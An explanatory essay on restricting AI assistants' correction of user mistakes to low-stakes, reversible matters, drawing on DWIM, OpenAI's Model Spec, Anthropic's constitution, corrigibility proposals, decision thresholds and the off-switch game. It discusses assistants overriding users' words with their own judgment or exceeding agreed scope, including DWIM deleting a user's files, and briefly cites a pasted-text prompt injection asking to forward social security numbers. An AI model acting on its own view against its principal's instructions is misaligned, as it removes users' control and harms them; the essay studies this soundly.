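# Restricting AI correction of user mistakes to low-stakes and reversible matters

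## What is the proposal, and which problem does it answer?

AI assistants are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out requests made in ordinary language. They answer questions and write text, and more and more of them also act on a user's calendar, files, email or bank account. Users sometimes mistype a request, or ask for something because they have a fact wrong. An assistant that notices the mistake can instead carry out the request the user would presumably have made without it. One proposal in AI safety is to allow this only where a wrong guess would do little harm and someone could undo it.

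### Three requests

A user asks her assistant to enter a lunch in her calendar for "Thursday the 13th". The 13th is a Friday, so either the weekday or the number is wrong. The assistant also has an email in which the user's friend suggested meeting on Thursday.

Another user orders a bank transfer to pay his rent. The account number he types matches the one he has paid every month, except that two adjacent digits are swapped.

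In the last request, the user tells the assistant to delete a folder of old project files to free up space, and adds that everything is on the backup drive anyway. The user is wrong, because the backup program stopped copying that folder months ago, as its log shows.

Each of these requests is a suspected mistake, meaning that the assistant believes it rests on a slip or a false factual belief of the user. The corrected request is what the assistant believes the user would have asked for without the mistake. In these examples, the corrected requests are lunch on Thursday the 12th, rent to the usual account, and a fresh backup of the folder before deleting it. Both definitions depend on the assistant's beliefs, which may be false. For example, the friend may have moved the lunch to Friday over the phone, and the landlord may have opened a new account.

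The assistant has four possible responses.

| Response | What the assistant does | On the calendar request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Acts on the corrected request | Enters the lunch on Thursday the 12th |
| Ask | Puts the question to the user | Asks whether she means Thursday the 12th or Friday the 13th |
| Comply | Does what the user literally asked | Enters the lunch on the 13th, the date she typed |
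| Hold | Does nothing yet | Leaves the calendar alone, say until the friend confirms the day |

No day that month is both a Thursday and the 13th, but a calendar stores dates, so complying with the user's request means using the 13th. An assistant that changes the date and tells her so is still correcting, because it acts before she answers. If she meant the 13th all along and only got the weekday wrong, the assistant has made a wrong correction, meaning it acted on a corrected request when the user meant the original one.

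### Slips, false beliefs and disagreements

A slip is a mistake in wording by a user who knows what she wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who forgets a "not". The swapped digits in the bank transfer are probably a slip too.

A user with a false factual belief writes exactly the words she intends, but she intends them because she is wrong about the world. The folder deletion is an example. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes a stock example from question-answering research in its grading instructions, the question of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The instructions accept a model that refuses to answer or points out the mistaken assumption, and a model that points it out may then answer under a corrected premise. Answering a question this way does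 little harm, since a reader who gets an answer about real leopards loses only a few seconds, but deleting files under a corrected premise could do more.

Users' false beliefs also tend to appear in requests about something else. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies this with a benchmark of ordinary-sounding tasks that each contain a verifiable factual error. Some include a background story, such as a graduate student working on a thesis. The paper finds that the routine task suppresses correction, so language models let errors pass even when they have the knowledge to recognize them.

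In a disagreement, the user has the facts right and has said what they mean, but the assistant would have chosen differently. For example, the owner of the folder may know that the backup stopped months ago and still want the files deleted. The assistant may think this rash, but there is no mistake to correct, so the proposal does not permit it to act on its own view.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists different things an AI system might align with, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, and her interests. In a slip, her instruction differs from her intention, while a false belief makes her intention differ from what she would want if she had the fact right. An assistant that overrides a mere disagreement goes further and acts on its own view of what is good for her. *The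 Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people's preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by the circumstances they are used to). Only the misinformed ones are mistakes in the sense used here, since an underspecified request, such as "book me a table" with no time given, contains nothing to correct.

A rough way to tell a mistake from a disagreement is to show the user what she typed, or tell her the fact she has wrong, and see whether she changes her request. If she already knew and still wants the same thing, it was a disagreement.

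But an assistant that corrects a user has not run this test. It knows only that the request differs from what it expected, which is true in all three cases. If the owner of the folder had not mentioned the backup drive, the assistant would see only a delete command and a stale log, which fit both someone who is misinformed and someone who has stopped caring about the files. The false belief may also be the assistant's own, since the owner could have copied everything last week to a drive it cannot see. Even slips and false beliefs can be hard to tell apart, since the calendar user may have mistyped or may think the 13th is a Thursday.

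An assistant could also redescribe almost any disagreement as a missing fact ("she doesn't realise how much she will regret this"), and it would then find mistakes everywhere. The word "factual" in the definition therefore has to be applied strictly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* has a useful standard for its test items, which must each contain at least one objectively false and checkable claim. A mistaken belief about the state of a backup meets that standard, unlike a prediction of regret.

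### Why permit correction at all?

The case for correction starts with the ways literal obedience fails. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that artificial agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. An old example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. A more recent one is an agent that learned to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly and never finished the race. The requests above are more ordinary, but following them literally would also defeat their purpose, for example by sending a user's rent to a stranger.

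Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old Lisp computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A user whose command had produced an error could type DWIM, and the machine would guess the intended command, surprisingly often correctly. DWIM's users knew that something had gone wrong and asked for a guess, whereas the assistant in the present proposal would start correcting unasked, while the user still thinks nothing is wrong.

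Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned the case for disobedience into mathematics. In their model a human knows what she values and gives a robot (their word for any autonomous system) one order after another. The robot does not know her values and learns about them from the orders. She sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot can obey or do something else. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as

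Δ = E[R(a) − R(o)]

where o is the action she ordered, a is the action the robot takes, R is the value of an action to her, and E stands for the average over what might happen. When the robot obeys, a and o are the same and the difference is zero. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of exactly zero, and any gain has to come from disobeying now and then. Milli and colleagues then prove that a robot which acts on its best estimate of her values (the average over everything she might value, weighted by how probable her orders make it) never does worse in expectation than the obedient robot. The two behave identically only if she never gives a suboptimal order. In simulations with ten possible actions, the advantage grew as the robot learned and its obedience fell. More error-prone humans had more to gain in the end, though the robot took longer to get there because their orders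 were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

This is a real argument against blind obedience, but it covers less than the proposal does. In the model, the human knows her values perfectly but makes random errors in acting on them, and the robot cannot ask her anything. Such errors are much more like slips than like a false belief about a backup.

### Why fear it?

The proof also assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that real models will not be. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and the person can end up worse off than with a robot that always obeys. In their words, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Superfluous detail in the model does less damage because it makes the robot more obedient. In the bank transfer example, an assistant whose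 model of the user omits the possibility that a landlord might change banks will take the new account number for a typing error, and may do so with great confidence.

An underlying objection applies no matter how often the assistant is wrong. If it acts on its picture of the user instead of her words, she can no longer rely on her words to determine what happens. She would notice this most when she asks for something out of character, because a system that has learned her habits may take a change of mind for a mistake. In a related case, OpenAI requires its assistant to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest.

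Asking every time has drawbacks, even if it would seem to avoid both dangers. Questions take up the user's time, and she may be away when the assistant needs an answer. OpenAI also warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything automatically. A user trained this way would say yes to the question about the swapped digits without thinking, as she would to the one about lunch.

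### The restriction

Milli and colleagues conclude that for the time being robots should err on the side of obedience. The proposal is a compromise as well, but it divides the cases by what happens if the assistant has guessed wrong:

Under the proposal, an assistant that suspects a mistake may correct it only when a wrong correction would do little harm and could be undone. Otherwise it must ask the user, comply with the request as given, or hold off on acting.

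Below, "the restriction" refers to this rule. OpenAI, among others, has published similar guidance. An action is reversible if someone who notices in time and has the authority can restore the earlier state. Some actions are only compensable, meaning that nobody can exactly undo them but someone can make up for them at a known, limited cost, such as the fixed fee for a late rent payment. Read strictly, the restriction bars the assistant from making a correction that would be only compensable if it were wrong.

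The assistant may correct a mistake only when the matter is both low-stakes and reversible. Moving a conference to another day in 400 people's calendars is reversible but not low-stakes, because some of them will have rebooked their trains by the time somebody moves it back. A slightly wrong email to a friend is low-stakes, but nobody can unsend it once she has read it. The calendar request meets both conditions as long as the user sees the entry in time and no invitation has gone out. The bank transfer does not, because recovering money from the wrong account may depend on other people's cooperation. The restriction allows the assistant to correct mistakes but doesn't require it to, so it may still ask the user about the lunch.

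Here, "stakes" means the loss that follows if the assistant's chosen response is wrong, so correcting the user and obeying a mistake can have different stakes. In the folder case, obeying the mistake could destroy years of work, while a wrong correction usually leaves the user with a backup copy she did not need. The restriction depends only on the loss from a wrong correction, so it may allow correction in a case that most people would call high-stakes. In the bank transfer case, both losses are large, because either response could send the rent to the wrong account.

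An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the mistakes it suspects with 90% confidence are real. A well-calibrated assistant can still be wrong often. If it claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but four in ten of its corrections would be wrong if it always acted. Calibration matters for the restriction because the assistant has to estimate both how likely the user is to have made a mistake and how likely a wrong correction is to be low-stakes and reversible.

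In its simplest form, the proposal has a circularity problem. It restricts the assistant because the assistant may be wrong about the user, but it lets the same assistant decide whether a matter is low-stakes and reversible. Suppose the owner of the folder wanted the files gone because they were confidential. An assistant that missed this would think her request was a mistake, and for the same reason it would think an extra copy on the backup drive was harmless.

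## Who has proposed such a rule, and in what form?

### DWIM and the deleted files

In 1970, at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, Warren Teitelman added a program called DWIM, which corrected users' errors, to the firm's system for the programming language Lisp. In his 2008 retrospective, *History of Interlisp*, he traced the idea to his annoyance at a Fortran compiler that identified the word he had misspelled but then stopped. Later, while using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, he realized that any competent Lisp programmer watching him would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for.

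By Teitelman's own accounts, once DWIM was switched on, it ran automatically whenever Lisp encountered an undefined name, so it also corrected people who had not asked for help. Quanta Magazine instead describes a user typing DWIM to get a guess after a command had failed.

To correct a spelling, DWIM compared the unknown word with a list of likely ones, including names the user had been working with. It counted the letters that disagreed, allowed more disagreement in long words, and overlooked a doubled letter or two swapped letters. It made a correction only if exactly one candidate came closest and was close enough, which was a crude measure of confidence. *Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of the manual for Interlisp (the name the Lisp system took in 1972), gives the example of VONS, which DWIM would probably change to the Lisp function CONS. It could not correct CONZ, which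 is equally close to CONS and COND.

Users could choose between two modes for corrections that would change their stored programs. In trusting mode, DWIM made most of these corrections immediately and printed a line describing the change. In cautious mode, the default, it showed the user the correction first and waited for a yes or no. If the mistake was in a command the user had just typed, DWIM normally corrected it without approval in either mode. A few kinds of repair always needed approval, such as replacing a 9 with the closing bracket on the same key. After some repairs, DWIM had to rerun part of the program, and this also needed approval unless the functions involved were on a list of those safe to repeat.

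In cautious mode, DWIM asked the user before correcting, but if she did not answer within a set number of seconds, it usually took her silence as a yes and carried on. Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, mentions a user who has started a computation and left the room. A user who wanted time to think could press the space bar, which made DWIM wait indefinitely.

The manual's defence is that even when DWIM is wrong, "no harm is done". Lisp had already stopped with an error, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and she could interrupt the computation and undo the change. As Teitelman describes it, the system kept a history of the user's actions and saved the old contents of anything it was about to change. It did this automatically for operations typed at the keyboard, and the user could undo every DWIM correction. A footnote in the manual allows for one exception, in which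 a mistaken correction starts a destructive computation and information is lost before the user can interrupt it, but adds that this had not yet happened.

The best-known story about DWIM, from the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes an incident of this kind. By then Teitelman had moved to Xerox's Palo Alto research center (PARC) and had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter there, the program that carries out typed commands. A colleague wanted to free disk space by deleting backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. He typed `delete *$`, where the asterisk stands for any name. The interpreter found no backup files, reported this, and said it was treating the command as `delete *`. It then began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

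He had not mistyped anything. There was nothing to delete, so the interpreter would have been right to run his command and delete nothing. Instead, DWIM treated the empty result as an error and "corrected" his request. He presumably lost so few files because DWIM announced what it was doing.

The story is plausible, but its only known source is the Jargon File, whose entry does not name the victim, give a year or cite a source. Teitelman's 1972 paper describes the Lisp system and does not mention PARC's command interpreter. His 2008 history leaves the incident out, although he admits there that some people reviled DWIM. Corderoy (2020) repeated the story in *V9 shell*, on a mailing list about early Unix, but he copied it from the Jargon File, so his message is not independent evidence. The manual's footnote does not refute the story, since the footnote may be older than the incident and is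 about Lisp. Both of Teitelman's accounts confirm that DWIM corrected file names, which gives the story some support.

Even if it never happened, the story shows a gap in Teitelman's published rules. DWIM corrected typed input without approval, and a delete command is typed input. That was reasonable inside Lisp, where the system could undo what the user typed, but poorly suited to commands that erase files from a disk.

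A second example from the mailing-list thread is harder for the restriction to handle. Doug McIlroy, one of the early developers of Unix, had called silent correction "a terrible idea", and another member illustrated why. Suppose a user misspells the name of a directory she wants to empty, and the system quietly takes her to a different directory with a similar name. Her next command, typed correctly, then deletes everything in the wrong place. Changing directory is harmless in itself and takes one command to reverse, so an assistant that judged only this correction would consider it low-stakes and reversible.

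### OpenAI's Model Spec

DWIM usually had an error to react to, but a mistaken request to an AI assistant often produces none. For example, a bank will accept a transfer to the wrong account as long as the account exists. The assistant can then only suspect a mistake, based on the request and what it knows about the user. Several passages of OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) address such suspected mistakes.

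OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. Its own fixed rules, which it calls root rules, rank highest, followed by instructions from a product's developer and then those from the user. The assistant first gathers every instruction that might bear on the request, then identifies those that do not apply, which it should typically ignore. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later one replaces it, or if it is "suspected to be mistaken". OpenAI does not say how strong the suspicion has to be.

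The basis for correcting a mistaken instruction, rather than ignoring it, is in another passage, on the letter and spirit of instructions. Under that passage, the assistant should consider the intent behind the literal wording. If the intent is unclear, it should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. Some situations need special care, including when the user may have made a mistake, such as the forgotten "not", or may have included contradictory details. In these situations the assistant should lean towards asking "before taking any potentially costly actions".

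Together, these passages come close to the restriction. In the calendar example, the assistant could enter the lunch on Thursday and say that it had assumed the 12th. The rent transfer is potentially costly, so it would ask about the swapped digits. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant treats two parts of a single message differently in this way. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help writing her team an email that summarizes it. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search her mail for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. In the response OpenAI approves of, the assistant drafts the summary right away and asks whether she really wants anything forwarded.

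In other places the passages are harder to reconcile. If the assistant ignores the transfer instruction because it suspects a wrong digit, the rent isn't paid, and the user may not find out until the landlord calls. If it follows the passage on letter and spirit, it asks her about the digit. OpenAI probably intends the assistant to ask, since it wrote "typically" and put a cross-reference to that passage next to the words about suspected mistakes. But someone who read only the list of inapplicable instructions would conclude that the assistant can ignore a request because it suspects a mistake.

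OpenAI's approach also differs from the restriction in that it wants the assistant to ask before any action that could cause significant loss, even when the action is exactly what the user requested. The restriction depends only on the loss from a wrong correction, so it may allow the assistant to back up the project folder and then delete it. OpenAI's wording suggests asking first, because the deletion could cause significant loss if something is wrong with the request.

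OpenAI is more lenient than the restriction about actions that are low-stakes but irreversible. Suppose a user dictates an email to a friend and seems to have a restaurant's name wrong. The restriction does not let the assistant change the name and send the message. OpenAI mentions sending an email as an action that may be impossible to reverse and that calls for extra care, and it generally prefers reversible steps. But its instruction to ask depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a wrong restaurant name in a chatty email may not be serious enough.

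The most serious tension is over scope. OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. An assistant that corrects a request can easily exceed that scope, which OpenAI forbids even when it would benefit the user. The owner of the project folder authorized a deletion and said nothing about copying files to the backup drive. Yet OpenAI also recommends backing things up before an irreversible step, so an assistant could see a fresh backup as an ordinary precaution or as an action that nobody approved. Both passages are root-level, and OpenAI's rule is to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. On that reading, the assistant should tell the owner what the backup log shows and wait for her answer before doing anything else.

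A worked example about email supports this cautious reading. A user wants the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional messages. In the approved response, the assistant suggests archiving the messages instead so that she can get them back, and asks whether she agrees rather than making the change without her consent.

In all of these passages, the assistant judges whether the user may have made a mistake and whether an action is potentially costly. OpenAI gives examples of side effects, such as spending money and deleting files, but sets no threshold for what counts as costly. The user can make part of this judgment by agreeing on the scope in advance. In an example about a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for the bookings, and OpenAI suggests keeping such terms in a structured record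 that the platform can enforce. A budget like this would stop the assistant from booking a $6,000 flight, but not from moving a $900 flight to another day because it thinks the user got the date wrong.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its intended standard and says that its production models do not fully meet it yet. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how well models follow it.

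### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, a comparable document published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. This is very general as a rule for suspected mistakes, because it does not specify what counts as too literal or too liberal.

In its guidance on long autonomous tasks, Anthropic says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone its question or making its choices clear and reversible. But Anthropic thinks the moment before a potentially destructive action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

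This applies the restriction's reasoning more widely. An assistant that can undo a choice has less need to wait for an answer, whether it suspects a mistake or finds a gap in its instructions. Anthropic leaves more to judgment, though. The restriction forbids irreversible corrections outright, while Claude is supposed to weigh the downsides of pausing against the damage a mistake might do. Claude also has to recognize that an action is destructive, and the interpreter in the DWIM story did not check for this.

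### Two proposals from alignment theory

Alignment theorists reach similar rules by asking instead what goal to give an AI that may become far more capable than the people it works for.

In *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms argues for training an AI towards corrigibility and nothing else. By a corrigible AI, he means one that treats itself as a tool that may be flawed and tries to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to find and fix its mistakes. Harms does not want to add a second goal, such as the principal's happiness, because an AI that cared about her happiness for its own sake would have a reason to resist her whenever it thought she was wrong.

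This changes what could justify an assistant in correcting a user. Milli and colleagues justified disobedience by the better results it brings. Harms's AI would also have to leave the principal in control, so she would need to know about the correction and be able to reverse it. Harms counts a preference for reversible, low-impact actions among the habits of a corrigible agent. Such an assistant could presumably still enter the lunch on the 12th if it told the user, but it would have little excuse for changing her entry silently, however sure it was.

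Seth Herd's version, "do what I mean and check", is easier to state as a rule, and its name echoes Teitelman's program. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposes that an advanced AI's main goal should be to follow instructions as the person giving them meant them. The AI works out what the person probably meant, and checks with them before acting if it is unsure or if the action would have large effects.

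When an action would have large effects, Herd's rule and the restriction both require the AI to check with the user, even if it is confident. On small matters, Herd's AI still checks when it is unsure, even about a lunch, whereas the restriction would let an assistant that is only 60% sure go ahead, provided that a wrong guess would do little harm and could be reversed. Herd's rule would therefore produce more questions and fewer wrong corrections. Which rule is better depends on how much a question burdens the user.

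### Microsoft's guideline, and the versions side by side

Software designers have had a more modest version of this rule for some time. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2019), most of whose authors were at Microsoft, lists 18 design rules. Under one of them, "scope services when in doubt", a system that is uncertain about the user's goal should either ask the user to clarify it or offer a reduced service.

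The reduced service is useful because it lies between correcting and asking. A calendar assistant could show "Thursday the 12th" as a faint suggestion that becomes a real entry only when the user taps it. If she ignores it, nothing changes, whereas DWIM went ahead with its correction when a user was silent. However, the guideline applies only when the system is in doubt, so on its own it would not slow down a system that is confidently wrong about the landlord's account number. Under a separate guideline on the list, designers should make it easy for users to correct the system, but this helps only after the system has made a mistake.

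The table lists the restriction first for comparison. In every later version except DWIM, the system that detects a possible mistake, or is uncertain what the user wants, also mostly decides what to do about it.

| Version | What triggers it | What the system may do | Fallback | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction | A suspected mistake | Correct, if a wrong correction would be cheap and reversible | Ask, comply or hold | The assistant, in the simplest form |
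| DWIM, as Teitelman built it | Usually an error in running a command or program | Correct typed commands at once; correct stored programs at once in trusting mode | Ask in cautious mode, with silence usually counting as yes; stop with an error if no correction is good enough | Fixed rules on spelling and type of correction; the user picks the mode |
| Model Spec, by OpenAI | A possible mistake, unclear intent or an instruction of unclear origin | Make a safe guess and state the assumption, within the agreed scope | Ask before potentially costly actions | The assistant, within limits the user or product may set |
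| Anthropic's constitution | Any request; on long tasks, uncertainty or a potentially destructive action | Read the request neither too literally nor too liberally; go on working with clear, reversible choices | Pause for confirmation before destructive actions | Claude |
| Harms's corrigibility | Any action for the principal | Act in ways that leave her able to notice and fix errors | Tell her, and leave the decision to her | The AI, under the principal's oversight |
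| Herd's "do what I mean and check" | Any instruction | Act on what the person probably meant | Check when unsure or when effects are large | The AI |
| Microsoft's guideline | Uncertainty about the user's goal | Offer a reduced service | Ask the user to clarify | The system, as its designers built it |

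## When does correcting cost less than asking or complying?

OpenAI, Herd and the restriction disagree about when an assistant that suspects a mistake should stop and ask. Part of the disagreement is a matter of arithmetic, which needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that the user has made the mistake the assistant suspects.
- A is the loss from a wrong correction.
- B is the loss from obeying a mistake.
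- c is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay.

Assume for now that the user always gives a true answer. After asking, the assistant then does the right thing, and the only loss is c. Correcting turns out badly only if the user did not make the suspected mistake, which has probability 1 − p. Complying turns out badly only if she did. The expected losses, meaning the averages over many such cases, are:

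- correct: (1 − p)A
- comply: pB
- ask: c

The assistant should choose whichever of correcting, asking or complying has the smallest expected loss. This comparison omits holding because its loss depends on what happens while the assistant waits.

The figures below are invented. One unit is the nuisance of answering one short question.

| Request | p | A | B | c | Correct | Comply | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
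| Lunch on "Thursday the 13th" | 0.95 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Rent to an account with two digits swapped | 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 950 | 1 |
| Deleting the folder with the stale backup | 0.6 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 3,000 | 1 |

For the lunch, A is smaller than B because the user will probably catch a wrong correction when the assistant tells her about the new date, whereas nothing alerts her to a wrong date she typed herself. Correcting is clearly best. The assistant is just as sure about the rent, but a wrong correction there is 500 times as bad as one for the lunch, and asking is a fiftieth as bad as correcting.

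In the folder case, the assistant is only 60% sure that the user is mistaken, but it should still correct because an unneeded backup copy does little harm. If the files are confidential and an extra copy would cause a loss of 500, the expected loss from correcting rises from 0.4 to 200 at the same 60% confidence, and the assistant should ask instead.

### The thresholds

Correcting beats complying when (1 − p)A is less than pB. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + B), so the condition is

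p > A/(A + B)

If the two losses are equal, the mistake only has to be more likely than not. For the lunch, a probability of 2/7, or about 29%, is enough.

Correcting is better than asking when (1 − p)A < c, or p > 1 − c/A. Complying is better than asking when p < c/B. For the lunch, the assistant should therefore comply if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and correct if it is above 0.5. For the rent, it should ask if p is between 0.001 and 0.999.

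The choice between correcting and asking doesn't depend on B, the loss from obeying a mistake, so the restriction can ignore that loss as long as the assistant can ask.

The thresholds also help evaluate Herd's rule of checking whenever the AI is unsure. At 60% confidence, correcting has an expected loss of 0.4A, so it beats asking if a wrong correction is less than 2.5 times as bad as a question. With the figures above, Herd's assistant would be asking unnecessarily. If the loss from a wrong lunch date were 4 instead of 2, asking would be better, as Herd recommends.

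Asking is the best choice for some range of p only if c/B is less than 1 − c/A, or equivalently if c is less than AB/(A + B). For the lunch, that limit is about 1.4, so a question only slightly more annoying than the one in the example would never be worth asking, whatever the value of p.

The formulas make asking look worse than it is because they assume that the user either made the suspected mistake or meant what she typed. She may have made a different mistake. With CONZ, for example, the programmer had almost certainly mistyped something, but neither of DWIM's two candidates could have had much more than an even chance of being right. The user paying rent may have mistyped her landlord's new account number and happened to enter something close to the old one. If q is the probability that she meant exactly what she typed, the expected loss from complying is (1 − q)B, and p and q may add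 up to much less than 1. Doubt about which mistake she made raises the expected losses from correcting and complying, but not from asking.

### Chow's machines and Horvitz's calendar

Engineers faced the choice between acting and asking long before AI assistants existed. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) considered machines that read printed characters spoiled by worn type or electrical noise. Chow assigned a weight to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The machine could also reject a character, which in practice often means passing it to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimal rule for rejecting and how errors fall as rejections rise.

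Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts its most probable reading only if the probability reaches a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The machine should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no if it is below c, and reject in between. These are the thresholds for correcting, complying and asking when A and B are both 1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that rejecting must cost less than an error, since otherwise the machine would do better to always guess.

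A machine following Chow's rule only needs to determine whether a probability is above a threshold. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This makes the decision easy for an assistant handling lunches. For the rent, the threshold is 0.999, and the assistant would have to distinguish 0.998 from 0.9995.

Eric Horvitz (1999) applied similar reasoning to software that offers help unasked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside Outlook's email and calendar. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

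Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, then found how likely she must be to want the action for acting and not acting to have the same expected value. That probability is again A/(A + B), where A is what she loses when the program acts against her wishes and B is what she loses when it fails to act although she wanted it to. Doing nothing takes the place of complying because she has not requested anything. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats his analysis as one case of a more general result, which does not assume that asking, assisting and acting form a scale of increasing autonomy. It also points out that a question can itself affect politeness or the relationship, which a single number for the user's time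 would miss.

In Horvitz's scheme, the thresholds for acting change with circumstances. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted appointment window annoys her more, so the program should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act sooner. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves. LookOut's designers limited the harm from wrong guesses by letting the user edit the appointment before saving it and by showing a whole week when the program could not identify the day. Horvitz collected data on how long people read a message before they want help with it, but he reports no trial of whether the thresholds served users well.

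### The restriction as insurance

All these calculations assume that p is accurate. Suppose the assistant is 99.95% sure that the user has swapped two digits in the account number. Correcting then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for asking, so under the formula the assistant should send the rent to the usual account without saying anything. Under the restriction, it has to ask. If 99.95% is the right figure, the restriction raises the user's expected loss by 0.5. But if the true probability is 97%, correcting has an expected loss of 30, and the restriction lowers her expected loss by 29.

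The restriction therefore protects against overconfidence. The loss it adds is the cost of asking minus the expected loss from correcting, so it can't exceed the cost of asking as long as the user answers truthfully. The benefit grows with A, so it has no such limit.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is overconfident. Suppose that in some share of the cases where the assistant claims to be 99.95% likely to be right, the true probability is 97%, and that in the rest its claim is accurate. The restriction is then worthwhile if the overconfident share is above about 1.7%. At that share, the assistant is wrong about once in 1,000 corrections, compared with the once in 2,000 it claims.

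A few hundred transfers are too few to show whether an assistant is reliable enough to correct them without asking. An assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 times still has a 5% chance of making 3,000 corrections without an error, so even a perfect record over 3,000 corrections would only just support trusting it. Calibration tests can show whether an assistant is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but they need far more data to check a reported confidence of 99.95%.

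This also gives "low-stakes" a more definite meaning. Suppose nobody is willing to credit the assistant with more than 99% confidence, whatever it claims. Correcting then has an expected loss of at least A/100, so when a question costs 1, correcting can beat asking only if A is below 100. In general, a limit on credited confidence, p_max, produces a limit on stakes:

A < c/(1 − p_max)

A developer who refuses corrections above some level of stakes is in effect refusing to trust the assistant's confidence beyond a certain point. Instead of being fixed, the limit should rise in proportion to the trouble of asking. If asking is ten times as much trouble, the assistant should be free to correct mistakes with ten times as much at stake.

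The assistant may also be wrong about A, as with the confidential folder. The formula and the low-stakes condition then both fail because they use the same mistaken estimate. The reversibility requirement still offers some protection, because someone who really can undo a correction can limit the damage, whatever the assistant believed beforehand.

Unreliable probabilities are also a problem in pattern recognition. Chow's proof assumes that the machine knows the probabilities exactly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that a machine that overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another accepts readings it should reject in the first class and rejects readings it should accept in the second. Moving a single threshold cannot fix both errors, so they proposed a separate threshold for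 each class.

They tested this on aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to recognize five kinds of ground, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. At every rejection rate up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy on the accepted pixels than Chow's single threshold. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

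An assistant could require more confidence before correcting an account number than before correcting a calendar date. The restriction is an extreme version of this, since it rules out high-stakes or irreversible corrections no matter how confident the assistant is.

### What the robot models prove

An assistant might not need an outside restriction if its own uncertainty about the user gave it enough reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a situation of this kind. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can go ahead, switch itself off, which has value 0, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and she knows U. Its incentive to wait is

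Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the expected value of the better choice the robot could make by itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because she will stop only bad actions. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, Δ is positive, however confident the robot is.

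The game fits the rent transfer if taking the action means correcting the user and switching off means complying. Compared with complying, correcting gains B if the user is mistaken and loses A if she is not. The formula then gives Δ as the smaller of pB and (1 − p)A, which is the loss the assistant should expect if it picks the better of complying and correcting without asking. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but if asking a question carries a penalty c, the assistant should ask only if Δ is greater than c.

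The penalty for asking a question greatly affects what an overconfident assistant does. At 99.95% confidence, it values a question at 0.5. It would ask if there were no penalty, and its overconfidence would do no harm. With a penalty of 1, it goes ahead without asking, even if the question is really worth 30.

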